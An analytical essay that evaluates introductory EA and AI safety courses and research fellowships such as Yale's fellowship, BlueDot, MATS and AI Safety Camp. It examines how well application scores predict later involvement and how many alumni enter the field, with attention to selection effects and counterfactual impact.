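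Yale repeated the idea in 2021 for its own students, many of whom had not yet started their first year. Of the 15 who began, 12 finished and six stayed involved, five of them first-years. The spring course had 17 graduates, of whom four stayed involved. The summer course therefore kept 50% of its graduates and the spring course 24%, but both groups were small. If the two courses were equally good at keeping people, a gap at least this large in the summer course's favour would still arise by chance about one time in seven.

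Attendance in summer 2021 was 82%, the same as in an ordinary spring course the year before, so attendance probably doesn't explain why more people stayed. But the summer students were incoming first-years, who have no other clubs yet, and a friendly current student had recruited many of them at an event for admitted students. Organisers also invited the most promising graduates to lead groups in the autumn. Four of them led groups, which nobody from the spring course had ever done.

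Leading a group is a weekly commitment, so it keeps a graduate involved almost by definition and probably helps them remember the material. A course that relies on new graduates as facilitators therefore retains some of them because it has roles to offer. Hiring a few experienced people instead gives up most of that benefit. A provider with 40 groups could offer 40 graduates a role, or employ four to eight Teaching Fellows. BlueDot's participants may get better discussions from experienced facilitators, but fewer of them can go on to facilitate.

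Princeton's online summer course shows how large the format can grow. By late May 2026 it had more than 130 sign-ups, with 10 facilitators for 14 groups. That is just over nine sign-ups per group, or about seven participants if a fifth never start, as in Germany. Bluhm reports that Harvard, Brown and MIT were testing the same model after a promising summer at Yale in 2025. The sign-ups show that incoming students are easy to reach, but not that summer itself helps, because the audience, advertising and competition from other clubs also change with the season. Going online also let organisers use alumni and professionals as facilitators, which may be harder for a campus group in term time.

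### Weekends and retreats

Some organisers have run the course over a few days. The Tufts organiser whose retention figures were widely repeated ran a retreat in Maine in October 2022, partly in response to the complaints in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*. EA Finland and EA Estonia ran weekend courses in 2025 for people who couldn't commit to weekly meetings.

| | Tufts retreat | Finland | Estonia |
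|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Four days, residential | One weekend in each of three cities | One weekend in each of two cities |
| Sign-ups | Mostly personal invitations | 34 | 28 |
| Finished | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Money spent | About $9,000 | About €2,300 | €378 |
| Money per finisher | About $1,125 | About €115 | €27 |
| Staff and volunteer time | About 230 hours | 360 paid hours, plus volunteers | Unpaid, no total published |

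Weinberg (2022), in *Intro Fellowship as Retreat*, argued that students in a classroom debate ideas without treating them as reasons to act, and that several days away with friends makes them reconsider their plans. Four retreat participants quickly took a further step with the group or signed up for a more advanced retreat, a higher rate than after the weekly course. To Weinberg's surprise, feedback scores were about the same as usual.

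The participants were also unusual. Of the 21 people who filled in a general application form, only four expressed interest in the retreat, and two made it their first choice. Weinberg then invited people who seemed to be careful thinkers or excited about EA, and about half accepted. Three of the eight participants were already on a more advanced track. Four professionals joined for part or all of the retreat, so students met people working in the field as well as spending more time together. Weinberg acknowledged the selection effects and remained unsure whether retreats were better.

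Weinberg also listed 52 extra days of useful work per recruit as an advantage, because a retreat takes four days instead of eight weeks. Recruits would gain those days only if they changed direction as soon as the course ended, which few students can do in the middle of a degree. The extra organiser time is more certain. Weinberg estimated that a retreat for 12 takes about two and a half times as many hours as a weekly course for 12, or about 1.7 times after allowing for the benefits to organisers and guests. One reader added that friendships from a retreat often fade once people return to places where nothing brings them together.

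The Finnish course had a clearer result on what participants did next. Five of the 12 Helsinki graduates joined a reading group on *The Precipice*, a much higher rate than after the weekly courses of the previous few years. But volunteers had set up that group for these graduates, and EA Finland found in *Organizing EA Crash Courses* that overall retention was similar to that of its autumn weekly course. The organisers also rated their willingness to repeat the weekend course at 5.5 out of 10, against 8.5 for the weekly course, citing lost weekends, extra logistics and weaker relationships with participants. Some of that reluctance may fade, since they had run the weekly course since 2021 and had to build the weekend course from scratch. If it doesn't, a group that depends on volunteers will struggle to keep the format going, even if participants enjoy it.

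EA Estonia's two weekend courses came closest to testing a change of facilitator. One of the four facilitators fell ill before the second weekend, and the other three had to present material they hadn't prepared. *Running a Weekend-Long Introductory Course* (EA Estonia, 2026) reports no significant drop in ratings for those topics, and the average rating across all topics rose from 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5. But each weekend had only eight participants, so a real difference could easily have failed to show up in the ratings, and the organisers had improved the worksheets in between. They still concluded that an intensive course needs very good facilitators, because some participants talked over others and some facilitators were reluctant to step in.

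Applications to join EA Estonia also rose, from 29% of participants after the first weekend to 50% after the second (roughly two people to four). Organisers had learned that people thought "joining" was a formal commitment, so before the second weekend they explained that it meant access to a Slack workspace and a mentor for a month. This explanation may have contributed more to the rise than improvements to the course did.

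BlueDot Impact now offers most of its courses at two speeds, about five hours a day for five days or five hours a week for five weeks. It promises the same content at either pace for its six-unit *Technical AI Safety* course. Comparing these two versions is much cleaner than comparing a course in a beach house with one in a classroom, since the readings, group size and type of facilitator stay the same. People who can free up a whole week will still differ from those who can't, perhaps because they are between jobs. BlueDot could address this by randomly assigning applicants who are available for both versions to one of them.

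BlueDot has also tried a residential format, bringing 24 people to Berkeley for four days in late summer 2026 for *Context Week*. It wanted to see whether the event could help them understand AI safety and decide how to contribute. Participants read primary sources, argued assigned sides in debates and drafted memos about their careers. Some already worked in the field, so any later count of participants working in AI safety would need to separate them from the newcomers.

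### Projects

Northeastern's London group redesigned its course around a project because students on the career-minded campus had complained that the old version was too much like a reading group. The organisers kept most of CEA's syllabus, added project sections to a workbook, and replaced the last two weeks with a poster session and time to finish the projects. Fewer people dropped out than the year before, and more did the readings.

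The larger groups started that same term, as did new marketing that stressed high commitment. Organisers also made an effort to get to know every participant, with pub nights, dinners and study sessions. About 60 people attended the final event, compared with fewer than 20 the previous time, but attendance was now compulsory for participants. The author was not sure that the project had caused the lower dropout. The friendships and the marketing seem at least as likely to explain it, since the marketing may have put off less committed students before they applied.

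BlueDot's experience suggests that support affects whether participants finish a project and how good it is. Jones reports that in the June 2024 alignment course, after BlueDot changed how it supported projects, staff rated 56% of submissions as high-quality, up from 42% in March. More participants also submitted projects, so the share of all participants who produced a high-quality one rose from about 15% to 28%.

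BlueDot now runs a separate *Technical AI Safety Project* course, in which participants spend 25 hours on their own work and meet about eight peers and an expert for an hour each week. Unlike the facilitator of a discussion course, the expert mainly supports participants individually. BlueDot's *Mentor* advertisement allows four hours a week for this, or half an hour per person in a group of eight, and one hour for the group meeting. A participant who later does research has had something close to a small research fellowship, as well as a different format of discussion.

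### Controlled studies from education

None of these organisers varied the facilitator or the group size while holding everything else fixed. Education researchers have done this, usually with test scores as the outcome. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. An effect of 0.5 would lift an average student to about the 69th percentile of the comparison group.

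Springer, Stanne and Donovan (1999), in *Effects of Small-Group Learning on Undergraduates in Science, Mathematics, Engineering, and Technology*, pooled 39 studies and found that small-group learning raised achievement by 0.51 standard deviations and persistence in courses or programmes by 0.46. These are large effects for a change in teaching method. But the studies usually compared it with conventional teaching of the same subject, and students in both groups needed to pass. Someone who doesn't take an EA course will more likely read alone or do nothing, and neither the course nor the alternative leads to a grade.

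*Within-Class Grouping* (Lou and colleagues, 1996) found a smaller average gain of 0.17 when teachers split classes into groups. Groups of three or four did best, and groups of five to seven gained nothing on average. This fits Stanford's experience better than Northeastern's, though many of the studies were of schoolchildren who met daily in a classroom with a teacher on hand. Evening discussion groups also have to allow for absences, such as during exams.

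Peer leaders can be effective too. In *Educational Outcomes of Tutoring* (1982), Cohen, Kulik and Kulik pooled evaluations of school tutoring programmes, in which most of the tutors were other pupils. Tutoring raised the tutored pupils' exam results by 0.40 standard deviations and the tutors' own by 0.33. The tutors' gain supports Yale's view that leading a group consolidates what a graduate has learned.

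All three reviews measured learning, attitudes or whether students stayed on a course, and none tracked career choices. They give CEA and BlueDot good reason to expect that small discussions help people understand the readings. But people can understand the case for working on AI safety without choosing to work on it, so an effect on test scores can't be used to estimate how many people will become researchers.

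## Whether application scores predict later involvement or research quality

Yale's organisers thought careful selection was one reason their summer 2020 course went well. They rated applicants on seven criteria listed in the *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective*: altruism, a drive to do as much good as possible, willingness to apply the ideas to a career or donations, open-mindedness, enthusiasm, fit with the discussion format, and being new to EA. Filling the 16 places took 40 to 50 hours of work. Four organisers spent almost four hours sifting the written applications, held about 40 interviews of half an hour or more, and met for another hour to make the final choice.

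If application scores predict who will get involved, a selective course's apparent success is partly a selection effect. Otherwise, organisers are spending a lot of time turning away people who would have done just as well as those they admit.

### Yale's interview scores

Yale's organisers began to doubt their scores when a couple of people who had barely got in became extremely engaged members. For each of four past rounds, they ranked participants by total interview score and again by later engagement. They counted becoming president of the group as the highest engagement, followed by joining the executive team, then a little lower, joining the board, mentoring and coming regularly to events. Dropping out for good ranked last. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

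| Round | People interviewed | Correlation among those admitted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

Yale's group had been one of the few to recommend selective admission, but it withdrew that advice. It kept the application form and interview, but planned to accept everyone who completed both, could commit the time and didn't seem flatly opposed to EA's ideas. It had six facilitators, enough for 30 people, and would guarantee anyone left over a place in a later round.

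The confidence intervals are very wide because each round had only about 15 participants. They all include a correlation of 0.5, which would make the interviews well worth holding. When a reader pointed this out, the organisers replied that interviewing takes a lot of time and that four rounds had given no sign of a benefit. That is a reasonable basis for deciding how to spend their own time, but it doesn't show that the scores have no predictive value.

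Yale also gave applicants more points for being new to EA, which may have counteracted the other criteria. Someone who had been reading about EA for years got fewer points for this, but may have been among the most likely to join the board.

### Why studying only the people admitted is misleading

Several readers made the more basic objection that Yale had scores for everyone it interviewed but measured engagement only among those it admitted. One compared this to professional basketball, where height has little to do with pay among players in the top league. Nearly all of those players are already tall, so the weak relationship doesn't mean teams should stop looking for tall players.

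Admitting only high scorers weakens the correlation between scores and later engagement among those admitted, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Suppose interview scores and engagement each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 among all applicants. The score then contributes 0.4² = 0.16 of the variance in engagement, and everything else contributes 0.84. If scores are bell-shaped and the organisers admit only the top quarter, the standard deviation of scores roughly halves. The score's contribution to the variance falls to 0.2² = 0.04, while everything else still contributes 0.84. The correlation among those admitted is therefore 0.2 ÷ √0.88, or about 0.21, even though the interview predicts engagement among all applicants as well as before.

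Yale's organisers replied that in some terms they had rejected few of the people they interviewed. They admitted about 15 of 22 in each spring round, so the scores of those admitted still varied a good deal. Under the same assumptions, that selection would reduce a correlation of 0.4 to about 0.29. Selection in the autumn and summer rounds would reduce it to about 0.25 and 0.24, so the four results should have averaged about 0.27.

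Yale's correlations averaged −0.05. With about 60 participants in total, the 95% interval around that average runs from roughly −0.34 to 0.24. This is some evidence against a correlation of 0.4 among the people Yale interviewed, but it doesn't rule out a correlation of 0.3, which would have appeared as about 0.20. The results also don't cover applicants who never reached an interview.

Yale's organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who later got involved, and all three had reapplied and completed the course. Comparing later engagement among admitted and rejected applicants would mix the score's predictive value with the effect of the course, because rejection may put people off and the course itself may draw people in. One reader suggested admitting people at random from across the range of scores, which would separate the two. Yale later admitted everyone it interviewed in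 an autumn round, which at least allows a test of the interview scores without range restriction.

The organisers also made a narrower argument that the objection doesn't undermine. If the scores can't distinguish the strongest participant from the weakest one admitted, there is little reason to think they can distinguish the last person admitted from the first one rejected. Those are the time-consuming decisions, and Yale's final meetings had sometimes dragged on because the organisers couldn't choose between a few applicants for the last place.

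### LSE's opposite components

The EA group at the London School of Economics (LSE) repeated the exercise after its first introductory course, for which it had turned down about 60% of applicants. It scored a written application on altruism, academic and career prospects, open-mindedness, commitment and prior understanding of EA. It then put applicants in online groups of four to six instead of interviewing them one at a time. Each group discussed an article, estimated the number of piano tuners in London, and debated whether it would be better to remove 100 tonnes of carbon from the atmosphere or save a child from malaria, while a facilitator took notes.

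LSE's total score did not predict engagement with the group either, but its two parts did when the organisers separated them. Engagement was about one standard deviation higher for each additional standard deviation in interview score, and about one standard deviation lower for each additional standard deviation in written score. Adding the two scores together cancelled out these opposite relationships.

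Applicants who scored higher on altruism and prior understanding of EA in the written application tended to engage more, while those who scored higher on open-mindedness and commitment tended to engage less. The organisers suggested that open-minded applicants might prefer to read widely, and that committed ones might spend their spare time on the extra readings instead of at socials. They thought the small sample was the most likely explanation, which seems right, since one could invent similar explanations for almost any pattern of results.

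LSE also asked facilitators to rate how much participants contributed to discussions, and interview scores predicted these ratings well. An interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a discussion rating 0.74 standard deviations higher. This is plausible because a group interview is similar to a group discussion. But facilitators gave both sets of ratings, and a good impression from the interview may have influenced how they rated participants during the course.

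The total application score had an R² of 0.35 with LSE's measure of overall performance, meaning that it accounted for 35% of the variation in that measure. When the organisers entered the interview score and the five written criteria separately, R² rose to 0.69. Some rise was inevitable, because the weights in a regression are set to fit the people in the data, and extra predictors let it fit more of the chance differences between them. On average, *k* predictors unrelated to the outcome give an R² of *k* ÷ (*n* − 1) in a sample of *n* people, so six columns of random numbers would give about 0.32 in a course with 20 participants.

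LSE's organisers recommended basing admission almost entirely on the interview. Their results were closer to Yale's than this advice suggests, since neither group's total score predicted engagement. LSE also measured engagement only during the course, whereas Yale counted who went on to lead the group.

The LSE group did have engagement records for people it rejected. Admitted applicants were 35% more likely to engage with the group, but the difference disappeared once the organisers accounted for application scores. They concluded that admission itself probably hadn't caused the difference. However, the scores had largely decided who got in, so few admitted and rejected applicants had similar scores, and the organisers could easily have missed a real effect.

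### Engagement and good work at BlueDot

Jones found that facilitators of BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course singled out 11% of the participants whose applications had received a "strong yes", compared with 5% of the others. But the grade did not predict project quality or attendance. Among the "strong yes" participants, 14% submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, and 28% missed no more than one session, compared with 30%.

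Jones suspected that two effects were cancelling out. The strongest applicants tended to be keener, but many held senior jobs and had less time, and some were already doing similar work and saw no need for a project. The results by career stage fit this explanation. PhD students produced high-quality projects most often (27%), while postdocs and professors, who presumably know more about research, did so least often (6%). The quality of a project done in spare time depends on how much time someone has as well as on their ability.

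Jones also noted that 20% of strong participants had received a "neutral" grade on their applications, compared with 25% of everyone on the course, and took this as a sign that the grades had some predictive power. This is weak evidence, because BlueDot counted anyone with a "strong yes" application as a strong participant, so neutral grades would have been underrepresented in that group even if staff had assigned grades at random.

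Jones looked up a few applicants BlueDot had rejected and found that some had already entered AI safety or were seriously trying to. These checks were too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that some promising people scored below the cutoff.

### Applicants to MATS

Research fellowships have far more applicants per place, and their organisers care more about research ability than attendance at socials. The most detailed figures are in MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 statistical analyses dated 10 May 2026 and intended to help plan that autumn's selection. Its summary sometimes conflicts with its tables, and where it does, the figures below come from the tables.

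About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, and about 120 (5 to 6%) received offers. In its published advice to applicants, MATS says it selects about 4 to 7%. In 2026, a language model first screened out people who clearly fell short and graded the rest on their research, technical and interpersonal skills. Mentors then ranked the applicants who reached them.

Applicants to the three cohorts before that one took a commercial coding test called CodeSignal. The analysis measured how well the test predicted admission using AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who was admitted scored higher than a randomly chosen one who wasn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The coding test's AUC was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 in the three cohorts, so high scorers had a clear advantage.

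Among people already in the programme, CodeSignal test scores predicted mentors' overall ratings no better than chance. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three cohorts. Almost 200 fellows had both scores, which puts the average correlation between about −0.23 and 0.06. This is much stronger evidence than Yale's.

Mentors' overall ratings averaged four things: skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. Coding test scores had almost no correlation with research execution in any cohort (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04). The clearest negative correlations were with commitment to the mission (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), meaning that mentors tended to see strong coders as less committed to AI safety.

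Selection alone could produce the combination that the unnamed author calls a paradox. MATS considered more than coding ability, so a weak coder who got in had probably impressed someone in another way, perhaps with an excellent paper, while a strong coder could get in with a thinner record. Among fellows, low coding scores would therefore tend to go with other strengths, which could hide a real benefit from coding ability or even make the correlation negative.

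The author recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The results support giving it less weight when choosing between applicants who are all strong enough to be admitted. They can't show what would happen without the test, because nobody knows how applicants with very low scores would have performed. MATS still used a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for some applicants to its winter 2027 round.

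### How much the whole application predicts

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports an R² for each cohort, measuring how well the whole application, including the coding test, could predict mentors' ratings. The summary gives the figure as "at most ~25%", but the table lists 8%, 34% and 26%, so two of the three cohorts exceed the stated maximum.

These figures are also inflated, for the same reason as LSE's. The regression for cohort 7 used the coding score, level of education and the number of skills an applicant had at each of three levels. The regressions for cohorts 8 and 9 added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. If the regressions counted the three skill levels as separate predictors, they had five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for each of the other two. The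 table below shows how much variance useless predictors would explain on average, and the adjusted R², a standard correction for this inflation.

| Cohort | Fellows | R² | Expected from useless predictors | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

For cohort 7, the application was no better than chance as a predictor. Predictions improved in the next two cohorts, when the regressions began to include reviewers' scores. In cohort 9, those four scores alone explained 18% of the variation, or about 12% after adjustment, as much as all nine predictors together. The reviewers seem to have noticed something in the applications that a coding score and a count of skills did not capture.

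References did not improve predictions beyond the reviewers' scores. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10 from their mentors, compared with 7.31 for those without one. But the difference disappeared once reviewers' scores were taken into account, and adding this type of reference to the regression left R² unchanged. It was still the type of reference that best predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant highly enough to consider an offer. Mentors' preference for these applicants could also narrow the range of people entering the field.

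Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of research quality. A single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in the four ratings, so a mentor who likes a fellow's work probably rates the fellow higher on all four. Some mentors are also more generous than others, and some projects fail. No application form could predict those differences, so applications may predict ability better than they predict the ratings.

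In summer 2026, a group of mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI gave applicants a five-hour research engineering test that had been designed separately from MATS's own scoring. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between test scores and MATS's combined application scores among the 87 people who completed the test (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26). All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction applies strongly here.

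The same combined score was better at predicting which applicants mentors would rank in the whole pool (AUC 0.82) than among those who had reached the mentors (AUC 0.68). The higher figure overstates the score's accuracy because MATS used the score to decide who reached the mentors, and mentors could not rank people it had screened out. The lower figure better reflects the mentors' judgement but leaves out most of the weak applicants, whom the score may be best at identifying.

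Publications after the programme are a more concrete outcome, though they depend on fellows having had time to write. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 across four cohorts for predicting who would publish. An applicant's existing publication record was the best predictor in the two cohorts where it was available. However, the analysis tested each formula on the same fellows used to build it. The smallest sample had 21 people, and a formula with several adjustable weights can fit that few people well by luck. It is plausible even without this analysis that people who have published will publish again, but this also suggests that many of them would have done so without MATS.

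If better selection were producing much better fellows, their ratings might rise as competition grew. *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment from inside the organisation, reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings have risen steadily. The average ratings in MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, which were 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for cohorts 6 to 9, barely support the claim of a steady rise. However, mentors may judge each fellow against others they have supervised recently, so the average could stay near 7 however much fellows improved.

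MATS found that applications predicted little about later performance, and a study of medical training had a similar result. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared application data with the performance of new doctors in five emergency medicine training programmes and found that selection factors did not correlate with performance. Like MATS, they could study only people who had been selected.

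### When it pays to be selective

A score that predicts performance only weakly can still be useful if there are enough applicants for each place. The expected gain from selection is the correlation between score and performance, multiplied by how many standard deviations above average the selected people scored. If the correlation is 0.2, admitting 15 of 22 applicants to a course would raise participants' average performance by about 0.1 standard deviations, which puts a typical participant at the 54th percentile of applicants instead of the 50th. A fellowship that admits 5% would gain about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to reach the 66th percentile.

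The case for ranking applicants to introductory courses is weak. Even if Yale's interviews were better than its data suggest, they could have improved its spring rounds only slightly, and every rejection risked losing someone who would have gone on to run the group. A group with enough facilitators would do better to admit everyone willing to commit and use the interview time to run another discussion. Interviews may still be worthwhile for explaining the commitment or discouraging people who would disrupt the course, but neither requires ranking applicants.

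The evidence supports using scores to reject the weakest applicants to research fellowships, but gives much less support to fine distinctions near the top. In 2023, ERA, a Cambridge research fellowship, received 631 applications, interviewed 80 people and accepted 31. *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) reports that the interviews changed the ranking of applicants considerably, which the organisers took as a reason to keep holding them. But random interview scores would also change the ranking. To find out whether the new ranking was better, ERA would have to compare both application and interview scores with the research that fellows went on to produce.

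Organisers should also be careful about using a score meant for one purpose as evidence for another. Yale's engagement ranking puts the group's president at the top, but running a student society takes organisation and sociability that a researcher may not need. Someone who skipped every social to study mathematics would rank near the bottom. A good researcher also need not have been a committed member of the movement. AK. and Ben_West (2022), in *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?*, looked at 492 applicants for eight jobs at CEA, where familiarity with EA might be expected to help most. Applicants who had attended a major EA conference or read an EA book were somewhat more likely to advance, but the relationship was noisy, and they advised against filtering strongly on these signals. They measured progress through the hiring process, not job performance.

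An accurate forecast of who will become a good researcher would still not show whom a programme can help most, since the strongest applicants may well succeed without it. ERA's organisers considered favouring people without good alternatives for the summer. They decided not to ask applicants about their other plans, because anyone who guessed the question's purpose would have a reason to make those plans sound worse.

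## Where graduates went: studies that track alumni

Programme staff can usually find out where their alumni work, because people in AI safety tend to list their jobs on LinkedIn and put their names on papers. The share of graduates they report working in the field ranges from a quarter to four-fifths. Much of that range comes from differences in whom they counted, how long they waited before checking, and how close participants already were to the field when they applied.

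### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

BlueDot Impact offered 342 people a place on its 2022 alignment course. Staff reviewed their CVs, experience and career plans and judged that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 staff surveyed the group and looked for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts. They found 123 people (36%) working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105. BlueDot gives the 2024 share as 37%.

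BlueDot counted everyone it had offered a place, including people who dropped out or never came, so a high dropout rate couldn't inflate the result. Staff also searched for people instead of relying on them to reply. They counted anyone they couldn't trace as outside the field, so the 36% figure may be slightly too low. But staff decided what counted as AI safety work for their own alumni, and they had an interest in finding a lot of it.

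Of the 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot credits the course only with helping these people find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. Staff compared those plans with what the 20 had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course. At the end of its write-up, however, BlueDot makes this claim about all 20.

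If we accept all 20, then 103 of the 342 people, or 30%, would have been working on AI safety by 2024 anyway. The counterfactual effect is the remaining 6 percentage points.

The course may have brought more or fewer than 20 people into the field. Applicants to an AI safety course have a reason to sound interested in AI safety, so the 85 may include people who were only curious until the course persuaded them. But someone with no plans in January 2022 might have changed their mind because ChatGPT came out that November. BlueDot doesn't report how many of the 342 had expressed no interest at the start. If 200 had, only a tenth of them entered the field within two years, but if 40 had, half did, and AI news alone seems unlikely to explain that.

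The field was also growing quickly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports more than 300 researchers with the AI governance tag on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. At that pace, a field would reach about three and a half times its size in two years. The 18 people BlueDot started with would have become 64 by 2024, which accounts for 46 of the 105 additions. This check is very rough, because the tag covers governance while the course was mostly technical, some established academics will have just added the tag, and BlueDot's own alumni are part of the growth. But people who apply for an AI safety course are surely more likely than most to enter a growing field, so growth alone could plausibly account for more than 46. BlueDot's own split, in which 85 of the 105 were already heading for the field, looks reasonable.

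### A quarter within six months

BlueDot Impact now claims on its front page that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months. That would be much faster than in the 2022 course, where the net increase was 31% of everyone offered a place, over about two years. If those people had entered at a steady rate, about 8% would have done so in the first six months.

Some of the difference must come from counting graduates instead of everyone offered a place. The courses have also changed a lot since 2022, there are more jobs, and BlueDot now gives some people grants to leave their jobs and move into the field. "Impactful roles" may be a broader category than full-time AI safety work, since the courses also cover biosecurity. BlueDot doesn't define the phrase on the page or explain how it follows people up.

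The 25% probably doesn't apply to all of BlueDot's past participants. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, which would be most of the field if, as the same page states, "only a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well. The figure more likely describes recent graduates or includes jobs that other counts of the field leave out.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks or months. It commissioned an evaluation from Arb Research, which Holton and Yagudin published in January 2024. They looked up 101 participants from three online camps and also surveyed participants from every camp, of whom 24 replied. Depending on the method, the share of participants whom the camp brought into the field could be anywhere from under 2% to over 20%:

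| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had no AI publications before the camp and at least one afterwards | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| Said in the survey that the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| The same four, assuming the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

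Holton and Yagudin preferred the 8% estimate and gave a 70% chance that the true rate was between 5% and 10% if the camp continued unchanged. Even if they judged every case correctly, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 4% to 15%, because the sample had only 101 people.

Sorting the camp's participants by experience may misjudge whom the camp influenced. The eight would leave out an experienced machine learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety, and include a beginner who had been planning a safety career for years. BlueDot sorted people by their stated plans instead, so its method would tend to make different mistakes. The two methods still gave similar answers, 8% for the camp and 6% for BlueDot's course. That is mildly reassuring, though both figures depend on guesses about what individuals would otherwise have done.

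The evaluators had some ties to the camp. Arb's directors, one of whom is Yagudin, had attended it, and its organisers could comment on the draft. AI Safety Camp's fundraising appeal for an eleventh round lists Arb's two founders among its alumni successes. Holton, who carried out the investigation, had expected that nearly everyone was already heading into AI safety and was surprised to find several people who had clearly changed direction.

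AI Safety Camp also keeps its own tally, which counts 43 jobs in AI safety and ten organisations founded by alumni. The tally includes only positions that organisers know about, so the true number could well be higher, but it doesn't show how many alumni would have done the same without the camp.

### MATS and the people who didn't reply

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ended in summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reports the two groups together as 78%.

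That 78% is about 56 people. If none of the 85 people who didn't reply were working on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them were, it would be 141 out of 157, or 90%.

The range is even wider for capabilities work, making AI systems more powerful. Critics worry that safety programmes train people who then do this instead. Only one respondent (1.4%) chose this category, but the same calculation gives a range of 1% to 55% of all alumni. Two more alumni chose it in replies that came too late to count. The category is also loose. MATS published these three people's descriptions of their jobs. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment, and the third was at an incubator with start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

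Later figures suggest that the true share is much closer to 78% than to 36%. MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up every alumnus's job separately. It reported in its call for applications to the ninth round that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. It gave about the same figures when recruiting for summer 2026, by which time it had trained 446 fellows. If the 80% comes from looking up alumni's jobs, those who ignored the survey were about as likely to be in the field as those who answered.

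### What MATS changed

Many MATS fellows already have research experience and might have entered the field without the programme. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made a similar point in response to Holton and Yagudin's evaluation, writing that MATS emphasises acceleration over conversion because training a researcher takes a long time and depends on a few mentors. He thought that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

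If Kidd is right, many fellows would still have become safety researchers without MATS, only later and with less help. The 80% is then mostly a selection effect, and working years gained would be a better measure of what MATS achieved. MATS asked alumni about speed in its 2024 survey, but published percentages only for publications. 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months, while 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The 78% is hard to use because it combines two answers, and "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. The most common kind of publication was also a post on the forum LessWrong, which takes far less work than a conference paper.

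One respondent said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and weren't sure the change was for the better. Another came away feeling that they didn't belong in the AI safety community.

In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, alumni most often credited MATS with better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21) (MATS, 2026). MATS had trained about 450 people by then, so a little over a quarter replied.

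The last three of those answers are about getting hired, and employers confirm that this matters. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said the best sign of a good candidate was having worked with them directly, or a strong reference from a trusted colleague. They also said they couldn't hire many juniors because they had too few senior people to supervise them.

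A fellowship's effect on its participants' careers can be much larger than its effect on the size of the field, which is a problem for every count of alumni in jobs. Suppose a MATS fellow gets an organisation's only opening because of a mentor's reference. Without the fellowship, the organisation would probably have hired someone else. The fellow can truthfully credit MATS for the job, but the field has gained only the difference between the two candidates. That may still be worth a lot if the fellow is much better, or if good candidates allow organisations to grow. Alumni who found new organisations also create jobs that didn't exist before.

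### Comparing the percentages

GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship, but it doesn't say how many people this covers. Its measure is stricter than MATS's, so its lower figure doesn't show that it does worse. The other 40% includes people in graduate school, in temporary jobs and in other parts of AI safety, many of whom MATS would probably count as successes. If MATS had counted only jobs and internships in its 2024 survey, its share would have been 49%.

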